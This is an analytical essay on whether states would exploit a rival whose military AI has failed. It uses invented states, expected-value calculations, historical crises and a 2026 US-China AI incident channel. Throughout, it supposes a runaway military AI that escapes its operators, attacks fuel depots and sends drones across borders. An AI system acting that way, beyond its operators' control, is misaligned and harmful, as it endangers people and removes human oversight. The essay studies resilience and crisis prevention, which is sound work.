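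Declassified documents that the National Security Archive published in 2001 show that American officials were unsure whether the Soviet Union would strike China. The State Department put the chance at "substantially less than fifty-fifty", Gerson reports. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, took the danger more seriously, especially after American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stand down in late August, which can precede an attack. Officials decided to stay neutral because they thought open support for China would ruin relations with the Soviet Union, while support for the Soviet Union might encourage it to strike.

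A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and military bases. Gerson found no support for this in the available archives. The only reference he found to American nuclear forces in this context was a recommendation to raise their alert level if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons against China.

The United States secretly put some of its nuclear forces on alert in October 1969. One common explanation is that President Nixon meant to deter a Soviet strike on China, and another is that he wanted to pressure the Soviet Union over Vietnam. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) describes a memo in which the most senior American general wrote that he couldn't judge the alert's success because he didn't know its objectives. Soviet officers must also have struggled to work out what the alert meant.

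The American response probably did little to prevent an attack. Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, though he thinks they may have given more thought to a conventional one. In his view, they made the threats mainly to push China into negotiations. China, which had a huge army, also gave them a reason to hold back by warning that it would answer an attack with a long ground war.

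The United States affected China's behaviour. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that the Soviet Union had been asking Communist governments in Eastern Europe about an attack on China's nuclear programme. Gerson argues that this convinced Chinese leaders that the danger was real. They ordered preparations for war and soon agreed to talks, as the Soviet Union had wanted. But they came to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and on 18 October they put their nuclear forces on full alert. Gerson says this is the only time they have done so.

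If Dunmore announced that Brant had asked about an attack, the announcement would give Calder useful warning, but it might also frighten officers whose radars don't work into dispersing the submarines. A private warning to Brant, backed by ships near the islands, would carry less of that risk.

China's position in 1969 was only partly like Calder's. China's army still worked, and Gerson notes that the country was calmer in March 1969 than at the height of the Cultural Revolution. The Soviet Union was also threatening a nuclear force that was likely to grow, so the motive for an attack would have been mostly preventive.

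### An ally that says no

Brant's friends may be better placed than Dunmore to stop the AI, since they can take away things it needs. On 23 June 2023 the Wagner group turned its troops against Russia's military leadership, then called off the mutiny about a day later. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it didn't have to decide whether to start a war, but it could have used the chaos to strike inside Russia.

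The Biden administration asked Ukrainian officials not to carry out covert attacks inside Russia during the mutiny, according to American officials quoted in the New York Times report *U.S. Advised Ukraine Against Covert Attacks in Russia During Mutiny, Officials Say* (Barnes, Schmitt and Troianovski, 2023). Two days before that report, CNN cited one unnamed Western official as saying that allies had given Ukraine similar advice (summarised in the Kyiv Independent by Khalilova, 2023). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reports that the allies passed on the message through foreign ministers, their deputies and ambassadors. The official summed up the message as "don't rock the boat", although the Ukrainians were free to exploit opportunities on their own territory.

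The two reports agree, but both rely on anonymous officials who had an interest in the story. Fortune reported in 2023 that President Biden and his allies wanted to be seen staying out, because they worried that Putin could use claims of Western involvement to rally Russians behind him. Leaking the advice helped show that they had stayed out. The reports also don't establish that Ukraine cancelled a planned attack, so they are better evidence that allies ask for restraint than that such requests affect what a country does.

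Ukraine depended on these governments for weapons, so it had good reason to listen to them. If Brant depends on an ally in the same way, the ally's displeasure reduces the value of attacking. When there is no other third power, that reduction has to be at least 0.20 to stop an attack in the one-year window. If Brant already fears that Dunmore will intervene, 0.05 is enough, so even an ally with modest influence can prevent the attack.

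But the ally has to act quickly. Kempkey and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times may make it harder for great powers to restrain the states they support. They say great powers were able to manage proxy wars during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide and because there was distance between a great power and its client. Great powers still failed at times, as when American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

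Their formula multiplies the chance that great powers join a smaller war on opposite sides by the chance that this creates pressure to escalate and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. They don't put numbers in it, but suppose there is a 40% chance that Dunmore and Brant's ally both get involved, and a 25% chance that this leads to a dangerous confrontation. If diplomats can calm nine out of ten such confrontations, the chance of a war between the two larger states is 1%. If faster weapons reduce this to eight out of ten, the chance doubles to 2%. Brant's ally should care about that increase even if it has no interest in the islands.

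### Other states that want a share

Brant may not be the only state to notice that Calder is weak. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), the political scientist Randall Schweller argues that states often join the stronger side in the hope of gain, even when they don't fear it. For example, Italy declared war on France on 10 June 1940, when Germany had nearly won, but gained only a small strip of land in the armistice two weeks later.

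A partner will also want a share of the islands in return for its help. If it raises Brant's chance of winning from 85% to 95%, Brant should give up no more than about 10% of the islands. Help is worth more if Dunmore may intervene. A 50% chance of intervention lowers Brant's average chance of winning to 70%, and a partner that kept Dunmore out would bring it back to 85%. Brant could then give up nearly 18% of the islands without being worse off on average.

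The Balkan Wars show how quickly such partnerships can break down. The Ottoman Empire had gone through a revolution in 1908 and a series of revolts by the time Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in September 1911. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro saw how weak the empire was and attacked it a year later. They captured most of its remaining land in Europe but then quarrelled over how to divide it.

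At the end of June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece, its former partners. Most of the Bulgarian army was busy in the west, so Romania met almost no resistance when it invaded from the north. The Ottomans, whom Bulgaria had helped to defeat in a war the year before, took back Edirne. By August Bulgaria had lost much of what it had won in that war.

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey compares outsiders who profit while others fight to a fisherman who gains while waterbirds are fighting. He lists expectations about how outside nations will behave among the main influences on whether leaders choose war. If Bulgaria's leaders had expected Romania and the Ottomans to join in, they would have had strong reason not to attack. Brant should also worry about outsiders joining in if it has a long border and would have to send most of its army to the islands. Even a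 10% chance of losing a province worth twice as much as the islands would cancel the one-year gain.

Fear of a third power may only delay a war, if the attacker can wait for the danger to pass. In 1971 Pakistan was fighting a rebellion in its eastern half, now Bangladesh, and India was arming the rebels. China was friendly with Pakistan and had defeated India in a border war nine years earlier. India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in August. The chief of the Indian army, Sam Manekshaw, later recalled that he had advised waiting until winter, partly so that snow would close the mountain passes to Chinese troops. Full-scale war began in December, and Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered within two weeks. Brant couldn't wait for months as India did if Calder was likely to recover in five weeks.

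Competition can also make an attack more likely. Suppose Esker, another invented state, wants the islands as well. With both Dunmore and spillover included, attacking in the one-year window is worth 0.50 to Brant, and holding back with Calder's best temporary concession is worth 0.55. But if Esker took the islands, Brant would get nothing from them. Attacking therefore becomes the better choice if there is just over a 9% chance that Esker takes them while Brant holds back, or about an 8% chance if Esker's attack would expose Brant to the same spillover cost.

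Esker's ministers might reason in the same way about Brant. Each government could prefer that nobody attack and still send its fleet because it saw the other loading ships. Somalia's situation in 1977 was different because it feared that another state would help its target, but in both cases another state's possible actions made waiting look more dangerous.

Brant might also attack a state that Calder normally protects and leave Calder alone. Calder's submarines are less likely to retaliate for an attack on someone else's territory, and Calder has few working forces to send. The American officials and analysts in RAND's exercise had a similar fear, that China might move against Taiwan while the United States was busy. Small allies of a paralysed state may need help from another power even if nobody attacks the state itself.

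### When the third power owns the computers

A runaway military AI could involve third powers in ways that a revolution or mutiny doesn't. If Calder rents computing power from a company in Dunmore, Dunmore's government may be able to shut the system down. This would stop the attacks on Calder's depots, but Calder would also lose the parts of the system that still worked. Dunmore's engineers might restore a clean version within days, so Dunmore would have a large influence on how long Calder stayed vulnerable. Brant couldn't bomb the computers without attacking Dunmore, which would make Dunmore's intervention much more likely than 50%.

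Dunmore might also supply the chips or the AI model that Brant's forces use. It could then threaten to withhold updates and repairs if Brant attacked, and could carry out the threat in hours without sending troops. Somalia suffered similar damage when the Soviet Union changed sides in 1977, because it had to look elsewhere for spare parts while its former advisers helped the enemy. The threat is weaker if Brant has spare chips and its own copy of the model, since Dunmore can't take those back.

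Several suppliers acting together would have more power than one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The proposal doesn't go further, but members could perhaps also agree to stop serving any state that attacks a rival during an AI failure. A member that wanted the attack to succeed might keep selling anyway.

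Shared suppliers can also make a rescue less likely. Allies often buy the same equipment so that their forces can work together. If Dunmore uses the same AI as Calder, the same fault might ground its aircraft, or its generals might switch the system off as a precaution. If this halves the chance that Dunmore intervenes, from 50% to 25%, Brant's expected loss from intervention falls from 0.15 to 0.075. Even with the spillover loss, Brant then gains 0.025 by attacking in the one-year window. Calder would be safer with at least one ally whose forces use a different AI.

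Dunmore may have its own reasons to fear the runaway system. In the earlier example, an attack by Brant raised the chance of spillover by 10 percentage points. If Dunmore has many computers that the system could reach, and a spillover would lose it five times the islands' value, Brant's attack would raise Dunmore's expected loss by half the islands' value. Dunmore might then defend Calder's engineers even without a treaty. It might also decide that Calder is too slow and bomb the data centre itself, leaving Calder weaker against Brant.

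Dunmore can respond to an attack only if it knows who carried it out. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, identifies three ways to avert attacks on AI development: making them fail, threatening punishment and rewarding restraint. He warns that cyberattacks and sabotage may stay covert, which undermines threats of punishment. A landing on Calder's islands would be obvious, but if Brant secretly interfered with Calder's repairs, Dunmore might mistake the delay for more trouble with the AI. Dunmore could still make sabotage harder by sending engineers to work alongside Calder's.

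Researchers have only begun to study these questions. Kempkey and colleagues note that work on advanced AI and war deals almost entirely with conflict between great powers. They think other wars will probably speed up competition in military AI, because armies test new systems in them and the results spread to other countries. Brant's attack could also speed up this competition, because any state that watched Calder lose its islands because its AI had failed would want to know whether its own forces or its neighbours' could fail in the same way.

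## Can rivals commit themselves not to attack?

Calder's engineers might contain their system sooner with Brant's help, and Brant's radar operators would be less likely to misread a stray missile if Calder had warned them about it. But by admitting that it has lost control of its drones, Calder would also reveal to Brant an opportunity to attack. Calder's ministers would be more willing to make the admission if Brant had promised beforehand not to take advantage of it.

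Brant has already promised in general terms not to attack Calder, since the UN Charter bans it from doing so. A new pledge adds something only if it is more specific or if Brant would lose more by breaking it, and it faces the same commitment problem as Calder's offer to share the islands. Suppose that by breaking the pledge, Brant would lose trade and trust worth 0.10 of the islands' value. The pledge would then prevent an attack that gains 0.05, but not the attack in the one-year window, which gains 0.20. The pledge is most likely to fail in a severe collapse, when Calder most needs the protection.

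### The channel between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Xinhua's account of the meeting didn't mention the proposal.

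Five days later the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's Commerce Ministry described the channel in much the same way, and added that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks and that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead it. The ministry said they had already held a first exchange and would hold another by the end of November.

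Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce far more messages. OpenAI's agents alone would have met it many times in 2026, but perhaps never caused harm as serious as Chan described.

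EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo thinks both governments would first need laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such laws, a warning could come very late. OpenAI, for example, took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

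Some of the vagueness may reflect a lack of time. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying the September talks were rushed and the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary, reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for agreement on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report it, what information it must share, and what should happen if it doesn't report.

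In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents and let the countries share testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next exchange for 27 November. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin described the exchange as upcoming. As of early December, there appear to be no public reports of whether it took place or what it produced.

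### Does the channel cover military systems?

Public accounts of the channel don't mention military AI, and economic officials lead the dialogue. Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders, but the agreement doesn't include this. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. That work might matter more for a country in Calder's position, because military officers would presumably be at both ends of the line.

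The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November didn't settle the question either. Their reported understanding about human control of major military actions covers how each country uses its own AI, not what it may do when the other's AI fails. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but hadn't discussed definitions (Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*). Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration on the day of the meeting that included a commitment to strategic stability.

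So neither country has publicly promised to hold back after receiving a warning. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel for much the same reason. But a deliberate attacker would also say the attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

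Calder could make its message more convincing by including details that a deliberate attacker wouldn't reveal, such as the stray drones' flight paths and the best way to shoot them down. It could also warn Brant about the danger without describing its own condition. For example, "Four of our drones may cross your coast tonight, and we did not send them" would reveal little about whether the rest of Calder's air force can fly.

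### The agreement of 1971

In an agreement signed on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. If, despite these safeguards, a weapon might explode in a way that could start a nuclear war, its owner had to tell the other side immediately and make every effort to destroy the weapon or render it harmless.

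| | The 1971 agreement | The 2026 channel, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| **What calls for a message** | A possible accidental or unexplained nuclear explosion, unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | An "incident", which neither government has defined |
| **What the state with the fault must do** | Try to make the weapon harmless | Nothing announced |
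| **How the message travels** | Mainly over the hotline between the two capitals, in use since 1963 | A direct channel, with no staff or location announced |
| **What the other state must do** | Act so as to reduce the chance of being misinterpreted, in unexplained nuclear incidents | Nothing announced |
| **How either side checks compliance** | No procedure | Nothing announced |

The two governments also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. But neither promised not to exploit the other's accident. Each also decided for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report, so a government that wanted to hide a failure could say it had seen no risk of nuclear war.

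Most of the required messages would have revealed little weakness. An accident with one warhead doesn't stop thousands of others from working. In October 1986 an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic. Gorbachev informed President Reagan, and the United States offered help, which the Soviet navy didn't use. The Soviet Union had dozens of other missile submarines, so the message didn't give the United States an opportunity to attack. A report of interference with the missile-warning system was more sensitive, because it could reveal that the sender was less able to detect an attack. Calder's warning would be closer to a report of that kind.

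In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union went further and promised not to threaten or use force against each other in circumstances that might endanger peace. That October, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might act alone in the Middle East, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world. The two countries didn't fight, but their nuclear weapons explain that better than the pledge does.

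### If either state could be next

Brant might keep its promise because its own AI could fail next. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes similar restraint in the First World War. On quiet parts of the Western Front, British and German units often avoided serious attacks on each other because they would face the same enemy the next day. Commanders eventually undermined these truces by ordering raids.

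Suppose Brant and Calder have several disputes, each over something about as valuable as the islands, and each AI failure gives the unaffected state a chance to win one of them. In the one-year window, attacking gains that state 0.20 of the prize's value. The state whose AI failed keeps 0.45 if its rival accepts the temporary concession but only 0.05 if its rival attacks, so it loses 0.40 when attacked.

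If Brant attacks now, Calder will no longer feel bound to hold back when Brant's system fails. Suppose one more failure will occur, a year from now, and is equally likely to hit either state. Brant's expected loss from being attacked then is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, or 0.18 after discounting by a year. Restraint holds only if this discounted loss is larger than the 0.20 Brant gains by attacking today, so here it narrowly fails. With further failures after that one, restraint would seem to hold easily.

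But this leaves out what Brant could gain the next time Calder's system fails. Without the pledge, each later failure gives Brant an even chance of losing 0.40 or gaining 0.20, an average loss of only 0.10. This equals d, one side's cost of fighting, because what the two states take from each other evens out over many failures. With a 10% annual discount, the pledge holds only if failures, counting both states together, happen more often than about once every four and a half years.

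The result also depends heavily on who Brant thinks will fail next:

| Share of future failures that hit Brant | Brant's average loss per failure without a pledge | How often failures must happen for restraint to hold |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | Restraint never holds |
| 40% | 0.04 | More than once every 1.8 years |
| Half | 0.10 | More than once every 4.5 years |
| Two thirds | 0.20 | More than once every 9 years |

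A government that has just watched its rival lose control will probably think its own system is better. If Brant's ministers expect to suffer a third of the failures or fewer, keeping the pledge isn't worth it to them, even if they are wrong about their software. An honest joint study of earlier accidents might help, particularly if it found the same fault in both countries' systems.

Reciprocity also works best when military AI is unreliable. If engineers made failures much rarer, each side would be more tempted to attack when the other's AI failed, because it would have less reason to fear being attacked during a failure of its own.

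A decisive victory would remove that fear. Suppose failures happen every three years on average and are equally likely to hit either state, so that Brant would eventually lose 0.30 by breaking the pledge. Brant should then forgo a gain of 0.20 from attacking. But if an attack has a chance e of leaving Calder permanently unable to strike back, the expected loss falls to (1 − e) × 0.30, and attacking becomes worthwhile once e is above one third. If victory is certain to be decisive, there is no later round, so Brant loses its reason to keep its word.

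Reciprocity therefore protects Calder much better in an outage, which leaves its aircraft intact, than after a runaway system has destroyed most of them. The same calculation also gives Brant a reason, if it does attack, to do far more damage than it needs to take the islands. The threat of retaliation by Calder's submarines may still deter Brant from doing so, since Calder would be most likely to retaliate against an attempt to disarm it for good.

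A useful pledge would need specific terms. For example, Brant might agree that for thirty days after a warning from Calder it would land no troops, keep its warships at least 200 kilometres from the islands and stay out of Calder's military networks. Satellites and patrol aircraft could check the first two terms. The third might be impossible to check, because Calder's engineers would have trouble telling the actions of Brant's hackers from those of their own AI. Calder could also cheat by sending a false warning and using the thirty days to fortify the islands, so the pledge would have to restrict Calder's movements there too.

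### Moving forces away

Brant can make its restraint easier to believe by giving up some of its ability to attack. It could send its landing ships to a port three weeks' sailing away and unload their ammunition. In the five-week window, an attack is worthwhile only if Brant has at least a 30% chance of arriving in time, and this stand-down might reduce the chance below that. The stand-down would help much less in the one-year window, because Brant could change its mind and still have months to bring the ships back.

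Calder may not have working radars to watch the ships leave, but it could buy commercial satellite images or ask Dunmore to send observers to the port. States have accepted more intrusive checks than these. Under a 1986 agreement in Stockholm, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries had to give 42 days' notice of large exercises, and other members could send inspectors if they doubted what they had been told.

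In 1991 the United States stood down some of its forces when its officials were worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal after a failed coup that August. On 27 September President Bush announced that he was taking American bombers off alert and withdrawing most shorter-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and neither government waited for a treaty or a system of inspections.

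The 1991 case shows that a country can stand down its forces quickly and that its rival may do the same. But Brant would be giving up a much better chance of winning a war than the United States did in 1991.

A stand-down can also leave the most worrying forces untouched, because Brant's missiles and hackers can attack from where they are. If Calder's stray drones might cross the border, Brant will want to keep its fighters and air defences ready as well. It could make them less alarming by keeping the fighters over its own territory and telling Calder which areas they will patrol.

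### Guarantees from a third power

Dunmore could promise to defend Calder until Calder's forces recover. As shown earlier, a 50% chance of intervention cuts Brant's gain in the one-year window from 0.20 to 0.05. If Brant had a similar protector, a pledge between Brant and Calder would hold even if failures came only about once every eighteen years, because neither could gain much by breaking it. Brant can check this guarantee by looking for Dunmore's ships.

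A written guarantee without forces behind it may be worth little. When Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Britain and the United States had not promised to fight for Ukraine, and did not do so. Dunmore might also be too far away to help, busy elsewhere or paralysed by the same fault as Calder.

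Dunmore could also make it safer for Calder to pay Brant for peace. Calder could deposit the money with Dunmore, which would pay Brant only once Calder had recovered, so Brant would have to refrain from attacking to collect it. Dunmore's inspectors would need to decide when Calder had recovered, and the agreement would have to set a payment deadline in case Calder pretended to be weak to avoid paying.

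Iran and the United States used an arrangement like this in January 1981. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, and the bank released the money after Algeria certified that the American hostages had left Tehran. That exchange took hours, whereas Calder's might last a year. Calder's could fail if Brant distrusts Dunmore, which is Calder's ally, so it would probably be better for a neutral country to hold the money. It could also fail if Brant's ministers want the islands more than any sum Calder can afford.

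### Keeping the forces working without AI

Before any failure, Calder can prepare its forces to keep working without the AI, which doesn't depend on Brant's word or Dunmore's courage. RAND uses the name "Rideout" for a strategy based on this kind of resilience. Pilots would need paper maps and practice in using them, headquarters would need radios that don't share a network with the AI, and supply officers would need to know where the fuel is without checking a computer.

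The model gives a rough idea of how much preparation is enough. If the failure would normally give Brant an advantage of 0.35, Calder's manual backups have to recover about 57% of the lost strength to reduce that advantage, D, to 0.15, the threshold in the one-year window. In the five-week window, they have to recover 70%. Backups can also shorten the window, which makes Brant's forces less likely to arrive in time.

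In 2015, for example, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because of worries that an enemy could interfere with satellite navigation. A sextant is slower and less accurate than a satellite receiver, but it can keep a ship from getting lost. Replacing software that coordinates hundreds of drones would be much harder, and some of those drones might be useless without it.

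Calder could demonstrate its backups by switching the AI off for a day and running a full exercise in front of foreign officers, including some from Brant. This would be more convincing than a statement, but it would also show Brant how the backups work, so Calder might prefer to let the officers watch aircraft take off and land without showing them the control rooms. It should announce the date well in advance, because a sudden change in radio traffic could alarm Brant.

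An exercise in calm conditions doesn't prove that the backups will work in a real failure, though. The backup radios may depend on a computer that the runaway system can reach. If the system has burned the fuel depots, aircraft won't be able to fly, even if their crews can navigate with paper maps. Skills also fade, and officers with a limited training budget will be tempted to spend it on the faster system.

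Good backups would also make it safer for Calder to warn Brant that the AI has failed. If Brant's officers have seen Calder's pilots fly without the AI, the warning gives Brant less reason to load its ships.
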